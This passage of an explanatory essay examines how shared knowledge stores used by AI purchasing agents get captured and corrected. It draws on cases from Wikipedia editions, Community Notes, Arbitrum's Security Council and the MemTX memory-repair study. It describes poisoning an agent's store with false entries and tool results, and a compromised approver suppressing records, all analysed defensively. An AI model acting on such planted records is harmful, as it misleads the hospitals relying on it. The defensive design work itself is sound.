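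The Foundation's main contribution was an independent report, which came afterwards, though planning began while volunteers were still discussing that ban. An expert on disinformation who is a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian started work on it in February 2021, and the Foundation published it that June. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of separate editions for closely related languages.

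Correcting the problem took years, even after it had been detected. The report blamed the global complaint process, which had evidently failed, and the lack of any adequate alternative. Each edition writes its own policies and chooses its own leaders, and Kharazian and colleagues describe the layer of authority above them as "incredibly thin". The Foundation's staff rarely intervened in local governance. Within the edition, the group controlled the post responsible for detecting fake accounts, so a local vote was unlikely to fix the problem.

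The type of evidence probably mattered too. An outsider had to know the language and the history to judge whether an article distorted Croatian history, but manipulated votes broke a rule that every edition recognised. That may be why proof of fake accounts succeeded where years of complaints about content had not. A glove store's higher authority would also struggle to judge whether a ranking procedure unfairly favoured Birch, but could easily see that twelve voting hospitals shared one address.

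Removing the group did not immediately repair the store. An agent reading the edition the day after the removals would have found much the same text as the day before. In mid-2021 editors were still rewriting articles, and according to the report, there was a risk that banned administrators would return under new names. Basic rules for administrators were in place by July 2022, but a policy on blocking users was still a proposal that October. One newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left too little time for writing rules.

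A request for comment about the Azerbaijani edition achieved less. It closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the governance problems needed deeper attention. Smallbones hoped the Croatian report had provided a method that might resolve the next case in three or four years instead of ten. Even at that speed, a purchasing agent that orders weekly would place at least 150 orders before the case was resolved.

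### Bans without public reasons

The Foundation acted more directly on Serbian Wikipedia. On 30 March 2026 it banned at least six users, including administrators and highly active editors, from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, report that three other administrators then resigned voluntarily. The edition had over 704,000 articles and only ten active administrators, so losing even a few was serious.

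As usual, the Foundation gave no public reasons. The bans were probably related to accusations of nationalist bias, which two Serbian magazines had investigated in 2024 and 2025. But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six didn't appear to be a coordinated group and included both supporters and opponents of the government. One anonymous user called the bans "a huge success for freedom of knowledge and opinion", while other volunteers protested in an open letter.

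This case also complicates the contrast between the Croatian and Serbian editions, on which Kharazian and colleagues based their explanation of capture. Without reasons or evidence for the bans, outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation stopped a capture of the Serbian edition, punished unrelated misconduct, or made a mistake.

On Hebrew Wikipedia, editors disputed whether a capture had taken place. In December 2024 a group of left-leaning editors alleged that a religious-nationalist faction had banned its opponents and then won elections in which they couldn't vote. They wrote that only 3 of 59 unjustly blocked editors had regained access. A longtime editor replied that most of the banned editors were right-wing and that the accusers had coordinated in private. The Wikipedian found the accusers more convincing but did not claim to know the truth. It had seen no response from the Foundation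 when its article appeared. It considered intervention risky but expected the dispute to get worse if the Foundation did nothing.

For the glove store, a higher authority could suspend a curator at once but would have to publish its evidence within 30 days, with private details removed. If the authority missed the deadline, the curator would return. This would limit the harm from a secret or mistaken removal without making the hospitals wait years for one that was obviously justified.

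### The higher authority as a target

Controlling an authority that can remove the curators of every store is worth more than controlling any single store, so Birch would have good reason to try. Companies and other outside parties already ask the Wikimedia Foundation to change content (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026), although volunteers handle most such requests.

Defenders of a higher authority reply that if different people appoint each layer, captors would have to take over each one separately. Suppose Birch has a 0.1 chance of capturing the curators in a given year and an independent 0.05 chance of capturing the authority above them. The chance of capturing both that year is then 0.005.

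This holds only if the authority can remove curators but not choose their replacements. If it can do both, Birch needs to capture only the authority, with probability 0.05, to install curators of its choice. If the hospitals choose the replacements, a captured authority can still dismiss honest curators and leave the store short of curators, but it can't control the content of the entries. A common cause of failure weakens layers just as it weakens a quorum. If there is a 0.02 chance that a takeover of their shared funder compromises both layers, the probability that both are compromised rises from 0.005 to about 0.025.

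Partly different groups choose the members of each Wikimedia layer. Editors elect the stewards, and the code-of-conduct committee has elected members plus one nonvoting Foundation appointee. But a layer with too few members adds little protection, and Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee* lists eight vacant seats, including the one for Central and East Europe, where the Croatian capture took place.

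It also matters who has power over the appointers. JNS's *Wikimedia Foundation removes anti-Israel board hopeful from ballot*, which is openly hostile to the candidate, reports that the Foundation kept them off the ballot for its board of trustees. Whatever the merits of that decision, a body that screens candidates for its own board has some control over who supervises it. In the glove store, the hospitals should decide who may stand for election to the higher authority.

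### Growing power of early administrators

Curators can also gain power gradually, without an attack. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed that as organisations become large and complex, a small group of early members comes to monopolise power and pursue its own interests. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill tested it in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using every revision to 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a for-profit company, from Wikia's founding in 2004 to April 2010.

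They used regression models that gave each wiki its own baseline and asked what changed as it gained contributors. A larger wiki was less likely to appoint new administrators. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors multiplied the odds of an appointment by 0.81. If the logarithm is the natural one, a wiki that grows tenfold has its odds multiplied by

$$0.81^{\ln 10} \approx 0.62.$$

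Existing administrators also did more of the administrative work. A 1% increase in accounts was associated with a 3% increase in administrators' edits to administrative pages, holding the total number of edits to those pages constant. It was also associated with a 5% increase in administrators' reverts of experienced contributors' edits, holding the number of edits by those contributors constant. Neither rate could continue for long, because a wiki doubles in size after about 70 increases of 1%, and by then those reverts would have risen about thirtyfold.

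This is good evidence that power became more concentrated on average, but weaker evidence that administrators turned against their communities. A large wiki may appoint few administrators because it already has enough, and reverting an experienced editor may correct a real mistake. On Chinese Wikipedia, a few people make many of the decisions about deleting articles, but the outcomes show no consistent political tilt. Shaw and Hill also found that some wikis stayed more democratic than others, and left the reasons to later research.

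Kharazian and colleagues, including Hill, took up that question by comparing the Croatian and Serbian editions. They also cite Schneider's idea of "implicit feudalism", that the software behind most online communities concentrates power by giving administrators privileges that others lack. According to *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022), it is still unclear whether open-source projects follow the same pattern. There is no comparable data on agent stores. Whoever runs a glove store that has grown from 20 hospitals to 200 should at least check whether its founders still hold all the important posts.

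### Capture and recovery over a long life

A store that operates for decades may go through capture and recovery more than once. A simple model gives it two states, sound and captured. Captors take over a sound store at rate $a$ per year, and a captured store recovers at rate $r$. If $x$ is the probability that the store is in the captured state, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-x) - rx.$$

In the long run the two flows balance, and the share of time that the store spends captured is

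$$x^* = \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

With $a=0.02$ and $r=0.10$, the store stays sound for an average of 50 years and then stays captured for an average of 10, so it is captured 17% of the time. The Croatian capture lasted at least nine years, which is close to the 10-year average, though one case isn't enough to establish a rate. With $a=0.01$ and $r=0.01$, captors succeed half as often but hold the store for an average of 100 years, so this store is captured 50% of the time even though it is harder to capture.

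A safeguard can easily lower both rates. Suppose only a unanimous vote of the hospitals can dismiss a curator. This rule would make it hard for Birch to get an honest curator dismissed, but equally hard for the hospitals to remove a corrupt one. A safeguard that halves $a$ does no good in the long run if it also halves $r$.

The long run can be a long way off, however. A store that starts out sound has the following expected number of captured years.

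| Years since the start | $a=0.02$, $r=0.10$ | $a=0.01$, $r=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 15 | 28 |

For about the first 29 years, the store that is harder to capture has spent less total time captured than the store that is easier to recover. A hospital that expects to replace its store after ten years can reasonably concentrate on preventing capture. The argument for easy recovery is strongest for a shared store that people expect to keep for generations.

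### When the model's assumptions fail

Both rates are constant in the model, but in practice they may change. The capture rate may rise as the store becomes more valuable or its early administrators more entrenched. The recovery rate may fall during a capture, because objectors leave and the captors appoint friends. Suppose $a$ is 0.02 and $r$ starts at 0.10 but drops to 0.02 once a capture has lasted five years. The average capture then lasts about 34 years instead of 10, and the long-run share rises from 17% to 41%. Recovery in the first few years is therefore especially valuable.

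The most important assumption is that captors can't block recovery. If they can, $r$ is zero and the store is eventually captured for good, however small $a$ is. Even with $a=0.01$, the chance of this within a century is 63%. Partial blocking is also dangerous. If one capture in ten is permanent and the others end at the usual rate of 0.10, a store with $a=0.02$ has about a 16% chance of permanent capture within 100 years. A higher authority, outside copies and the right to fork all keep $r$ above zero, but only if the captors don't control them too.

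The model also counts a store as sound as soon as its captors leave, although Croatian Wikipedia's editors still had years of slanted articles to rewrite. If repairs take two years on average and nobody captures the store again in that time, the 17% share rises to about 19%. The model doesn't include freezes or permanent closures, which can happen without a captor.

To keep recovery possible, the hospitals could vote each year on whether to renew each curator's authority, which would otherwise expire. If each vote had a 30% chance of ending a capture, captures would last about three years on average, and with $a=0.02$ the long-run share would be about 6%. Someone other than the curators would have to keep the list of voters, since Croatian Wikipedia's captors used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

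## Whether corrections should need fewer approvals than additions

A yearly vote on the curators comes too late to correct a single wrong entry. When someone reports that Alder never lost its safety certificate, the approvers have to deal with the disputed entry within days. They may disagree about whether removing it should take as many signatures as adding it did.

Supporters of one approval rule for all changes argue that a removal can mislead the agent as badly as an addition, for example when Birch gets Alder's inspection record removed. A single rule is also harder to evade, because if corrections need fewer approvals, Birch will label any change it wants as a correction.

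Supporters of fewer approvals for corrections point to the harm from delay. While approvers consider a new entry, the agent usually loses only the benefit of the new information, but while they consider removing a false one, it keeps acting on the falsehood. Some additions are urgent too, such as a warning that Birch's gloves tear, but an approver could act on that warning at once by suspending the record that says the gloves are sound.

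### A rule for each kind of write

A glove store with five approvers could divide its writes as follows.

1. **Adding:** Three approvers must sign every new entry, including one that replaces a deleted entry.
2. **Suspending:** Any one approver can make the agent disregard a whole entry at once. The approver can't edit the entry or insert text, so Birch can't bring in a new claim by calling it a correction.
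3. **Expiry:** The suspension ends after 14 days unless three approvers ratify it, which retracts the entry. Three approvers can also lift it early.
4. **Changing the rules:** Four approvers must sign, and the change takes effect 30 days later. Hospitals can use that time to object or move to another store.
5. **Irreversible acts:** Before the agent signs a five-year contract, every entry it relies on needs four signatures and must be free of any pending suspension.

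The agent also needs an instruction for when an entry is suspended. It could use the last approved version, which in Alder's case shows that the firm passed every inspection. If there is no earlier version, the agent could buy one week's supply from its current supplier and alert a staff member. Without such a fallback, suspending a firm's only record could remove it from the ranking.

The expiry period has to be longer than the approvers normally take to vote. If they need ten days and the suspension lapses after seven, the false entry comes back for three days. If the approvers stop voting, the false entry comes back however long the period is. In that case, the agent should keep using the fallback for safety records until a person has looked at the dispute.

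### One hour or ten days

The expected harm from a false entry is

$$H = \lambda h T,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of affected decisions, $h$ is the harm per decision and $T$ is, as before, the total time to correct the entry. The table compares a suspension that takes one hour with a vote that takes ten days, with $h$ at $5,000. The weekly cases keep the earlier figures of 20 days to notice the error and one day to update the copies. In the hourly case, they notice within two hours and the copies update immediately.

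| Store and agent | Wrong orders with a one-hour suspension | Wrong orders with a ten-day vote | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, weekly orders | 3.0 | 4.4 | $15,000 or $22,000 |
| 200 hospitals, weekly orders | 601 | 886 | $3.0 million or $4.4 million |
| One agent, hourly orders | 3 | 242 | $15,000 or $1.2 million |

The suspension prevents about a third of the harm for weekly orders and almost 99% for the hourly agent. A hospital that buys gloves once a week therefore has a much weaker reason to let one person suspend entries than a hospital whose agent acts every hour.

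Approvers will also suspend sound entries by mistake. Let $q$ be the share of suspensions that concern false entries, and let $h'$ be the harm per decision when a sound entry is missing. If the approvers take about ten days to settle either kind of case, the power to suspend does more good than harm when

$$q > \frac{h'}{h+h'}.$$

If a missing sound entry does as much harm as a false one, more than half of all suspensions must be justified for suspension to do more good than harm. If the agent's fallback reduces the harm of a missing sound entry to a tenth of that of a false one, about 9% is enough. Much of the benefit of requiring fewer approvals for suspension therefore depends on what the agent does while an entry is suspended.

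### A cheap power to censor

That calculation assumes honest approvers. If each approver has the 0.1 chance of compromise used earlier, Birch has a 0.41 chance of controlling at least one of the five, but only a 0.0086 chance of controlling at least three. An approver secretly working for Birch could suspend Alder's inspection record before every large order by claiming a safety concern.

Expiry limits each suspension to 14 days, but Birch's ally could suspend the record again as soon as it returned. If each approver could suspend the same entry only once a year without ratification, Alder's record would be missing for two weekly orders instead of 52. But Alder may have 50 entries, and the ally could suspend them all together or one after another. The rule must therefore also limit how many unratified suspensions an approver can have open at once.

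A strict cap also restricts honest approvers. If a forged batch of reports puts twenty false entries in the store, an approver who may suspend only three at a time has to leave seventeen in use. The approvers could set a higher limit for entries from the same source, though Birch's ally might exploit that exception too.

Timing also matters because a five-year contract may be awarded within the 14 days. Under the rule for irreversible acts, the agent would have to postpone the award, so the ally could delay Alder's contract but couldn't win it for Birch.

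Public reasons work only if outsiders can test them. Alder can disprove "the certifying body's register lists no certificate for Alder" within an hour, but "safety concern" is too vague to test. A public list would also show if one approver had suspended eight entries that all favoured Birch's rivals. This evidence accumulates slowly, so it is more useful for removing a dishonest approver than for saving the first few orders.

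These replies reduce the danger but don't remove it. Requiring two approvals would reduce it further, because Birch would have only a 0.081 chance of controlling at least two approvers. If each of the five approvers has a 0.7 chance of answering within a day, at least two will answer in that time 97% of the time. Two approvals therefore seems the better rule for weekly glove orders, but an agent that doses sedatives may need one person on duty who can approve corrections alone.

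The Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to cryptocurrency addresses, has faced the same objection. According to ENS DAO, the organisation that governs it, any four members of an eight-member council can cancel a malicious proposal, but the council can't propose or amend anything. ENS DAO also acknowledges that someone who captured the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to take away its power, so it let anyone remove that power after two years. A later ENS DAO proposal allowed the term to be extended, but only by a vote of the wider organisation. In the glove store, each approver's power to suspend could likewise expire unless the hospitals renew it, and approvers could be barred from suspending a proposal to change that power.

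### How long agreement takes on Community Notes

In Community Notes on X, contributors write notes correcting misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to general users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that many favourable ratings are not enough if the raters' partisan leanings would have predicted them.

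*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that successful notes take a median of 6.2 hours after they are written to reach "helpful" status. The mean is 21.7 hours, because some take far longer. The mean is the better guide to expected harm, since $H$ rises in proportion to delay. An agent that acted every hour would make about 22 decisions before the average successful correction appeared. Notes written later in a post's life succeed less often and take longer.

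*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9% never received enough votes for a verdict. The first note typically appeared 10.4 hours after the post. When voting produced a verdict, it took another 7.2 hours.

*Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that an average of 10.9% of notes were rated helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes. In Polish the share was 5.8%. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no notes rated helpful. A rule that requires agreement between opposing groups works poorly where few people take part, so it could also work poorly for a knowledge store on a narrow subject such as specialised gloves.

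*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) also reports that the number of submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59 from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore rose by only about 3% and were spread over many more notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) finds that raters also concentrate on a small share of the content, so many notes may get too few ratings or ratings from too narrow a group.

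Some of the notes X doesn't show are wrong or unnecessary, and the figures don't separate these from good notes that nobody rated, so the low success rate doesn't mean that X hides nine good corrections for every one it shows. X's raters are also volunteers who don't have to respond, whereas a contract can require the glove store's approvers to vote. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on volunteers to approve corrections than against requiring agreement.

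### Emergency and ordinary powers at Arbitrum

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, requires a small group, its 12-member Security Council, to respond. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token elect the council and vote on the network's rules. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out three routes for changing the network's software.

| Route | Approval | Delay |
|---|---|---|
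| Emergency action | 9 of 12 council members | None |
| Non-emergency action | 9 of 12 council members | 8 days, then a challenge period, then 3 more days |
| Constitutional vote | More votes for than against, with a minimum turnout | At least 42 days from the preliminary poll |

The challenge period typically lasts at least a week, so a routine action by the council takes about 18 days. Users who object can withdraw their money during that time. According to a proposal published on Goverland, the first wait used to be three days.

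The council's two procedures differ in delay but need the same number of approvals. Non-emergency actions once needed fewer, but token holders raised the threshold to meet a security standard set by L2BEAT, according to the proposal on Tally. Because any four members can block an action, the constitution recommends that no organisation hold more than three seats.

The council has used its emergency power at least five times. In September 2024 it fixed two faults that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*. In October 2025 it changed a setting to prevent another fault. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), the council received notice at 12:23 pm, and 11 of its 12 members were available for an emergency meeting. They received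 the proposed transactions at 1:48 pm, and the change took effect at 2:30 pm.

In May 2026 the council closed a loophole that could have let an attacker block the token holders' constitutional decisions. The fix took more than 66 hours from the first notice, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), but it was less urgent because an attack would have had to wait in a seven-day queue. Once the transaction was ready, the council signed and executed it in 40 minutes, about as long as it took in October.

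These two cases are the best evidence for a single threshold for corrections and additions. Nine signatures took about 40 minutes, and preparation took most of the time. If three of the glove store's approvers were on call and equally quick, letting one approver act alone would save less than an hour. But the council had a prepared transaction to check, while the glove approvers might first have to find out whether Alder still holds its certificate.

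In the other recorded uses of its power, the council froze stolen money, which resembles suspending an entry. In April 2026 it froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from a theft at the cryptocurrency project Kelp DAO. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to late on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported it just after midnight at the start of that day, so it probably happened on 20 April.

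The freeze had no expiry date. A proposal on Goverland estimated that releasing the ether would take about 49 days. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 90.96% of the votes in May favoured release, but other claimants had gone to court by then. The lawyer Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP* served a restraining notice on behalf of people who hold judgments against North Korea. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, the court later allowed a binding vote on moving the ether to a company's wallet, but the ether would still be under restraint there.

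On 29 October 2026 the council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after a theft from the exchange Binance. A vote on returning them was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Binance would therefore wait at least 54 days from the freeze to get the money back.

Arbitrum had a good reason to leave out automatic expiry, which would have returned the money to the thieves. But leaving it out of a glove store would let an approver suspend Alder's record in an hour and force Alder to spend weeks getting it back. With automatic expiry, the approver who suspended the record has to persuade the others to keep it suspended.

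The council acted before its reasons were public, although the constitution limits emergency powers to "a true security emergency". Several people who approved of the April freeze asked in the foundation's forum for published criteria. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had briefly given itself the ability to impersonate any address, which is a much broader power than freezing one account. The glove store should make suspension a separate function that can do nothing else.

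### Records the agent has already derived

Removing an entry does not remove what the agent has already written based on it. After reading that Alder had lost its certificate, the agent may have written a supplier profile that calls Alder unreliable, a lesson that Alder's region has poor inspections, and a note that Birch should get future orders. If an approver removes only the original entry, the agent can retrieve any of these and still buy from Birch. The profile might also help someone restore the original entry, since it looks like a separate source.

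The delay in the harm formula lasts until the last derived record is gone. Suspending a record within an hour achieves little if a profile derived from it stays in use for six months.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, propose software that tracks and repairs these records. An agent's write begins as a tentative draft that other agents can't see in their normal reading mode. Before the draft becomes a committed record, the software makes four checks:

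- The writer is confident enough in the claim, or the source has high authority.
- The claim applies at the current time.
- It doesn't conflict with an existing record. If it does, the source with more authority wins, and a tie goes to a user for review. The software rejects an outdated write that arrives after a newer one, whatever its authority.
- It doesn't depend on a record that someone is withdrawing.

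Another program blocks irreversible acts, such as payments, while a relevant draft is awaiting a decision. In its strictest mode, it also requires at least one record that has passed a higher level of approval, but that record can be unrelated to the act. An approved entry about delivery times could satisfy this requirement when the agent is about to sign a contract based on Alder's certificate, so the glove store would need to test the specific entries involved.

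When someone withdraws a committed record, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes beliefs and sets aside summaries and profiles so that the agent can rebuild them from sound sources. It logs an obligation to reverse any reversible acts and marks the rest as permanent. In the glove store, it would revoke the lesson about Alder's region and set aside Alder's profile. Logging the obligation wouldn't recover money from Birch, and someone would still have to cancel the order.

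### What the MemTX experiments found

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 cases. Sixty were traps, such as a stale update or a false tool result, and 30 were ordinary tasks that a system should allow. A harder set of 56 cases combined several problems. The table gives the share of cases each system completed correctly.

| Model running the agent | Main set: MemTX | Main set: best alternative | Harder set: MemTX | Harder set: best alternative |
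|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, agents using MemTX never took an irreversible action on a wrong value, while agents using the alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of cases. When Li and colleagues removed MemTX's repair of derived records, its success rate on the main set fell by about 11 percentage points with the two models they tested this way. MemTX used up to 14% more text than the alternative that used the most, but response times were similar.

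They also checked the software itself by working through about 5.5 million possible states. The checking exposed one fault that let a committed record depend on a revoked one. After fixing it, they found no states in which this happened.

The results support tracing derived records, but Li and colleagues wrote the test cases around the failures MemTX addresses, built their own versions of most of the competing systems, and used simulated tools. Nobody has yet shown how much harm MemTX prevents in a working business.

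Its failures are just as relevant to the glove store. In one group of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from. Every system failed all of these cases, because software can't follow a link that nobody recorded. A purchasing agent that writes "avoid Alder" without naming its source would create the same problem. In another group, the software correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent submitted it again in a new session, where it no longer counted as outdated. Birch's ally could also resubmit a rejected entry, so the approvers' decisions have to apply to the claim as well as the submission.

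When Li and colleagues applied the strictest setting to every write in a store with no fully approved records, MemTX completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases. The loss mostly disappeared once the store had such records. A new glove store might therefore begin with human approval for large contracts and relax that requirement as the approvers work through the entries.

Repair also makes the power to suspend more dangerous. If the agent has derived forty records from Alder's inspection report, one approver could take all forty-one out of use. MemTX treats revocation as final but lets users revalidate a record it has set aside. During a suspension, the glove store should only set records aside, and it should revoke derived records only after three approvers have ratified the suspension. If the suspension expires, the software can restore them all.

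### A trial of the two rules

None of this evidence compares a single approval rule with separate rules for additions and corrections on the same store. The hospitals could make that comparison by giving several groups of approvers identical copies of the glove store and letting agents use the copies to place simulated orders. Some groups would need three signatures for every write. Others would let one approver suspend an entry for 14 days. The remaining groups would need three signatures for a suspension but would keep the approvers on call, as Arbitrum does.

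Outsiders would plant false entries and report sound ones as false. In half the groups, one approver would secretly work for Birch and try to keep Alder's records out of use without breaking the rules. The hospitals would count the wrong orders caused by false entries, by missing sound entries and by derived records that survived a correction. They would need about 100 suspensions by honest approvers to estimate $q$ to within ten percentage points.

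If the hospitals could get three signatures from the on-call approvers within an hour, they would have little reason to let one person suspend entries. If the signatures took days, and quick suspensions prevented more wrong orders than Birch's ally caused, the case for a lower threshold would be strong. The trial should run long enough to include a holiday and several months without an emergency, when approvers are most likely to stop answering.
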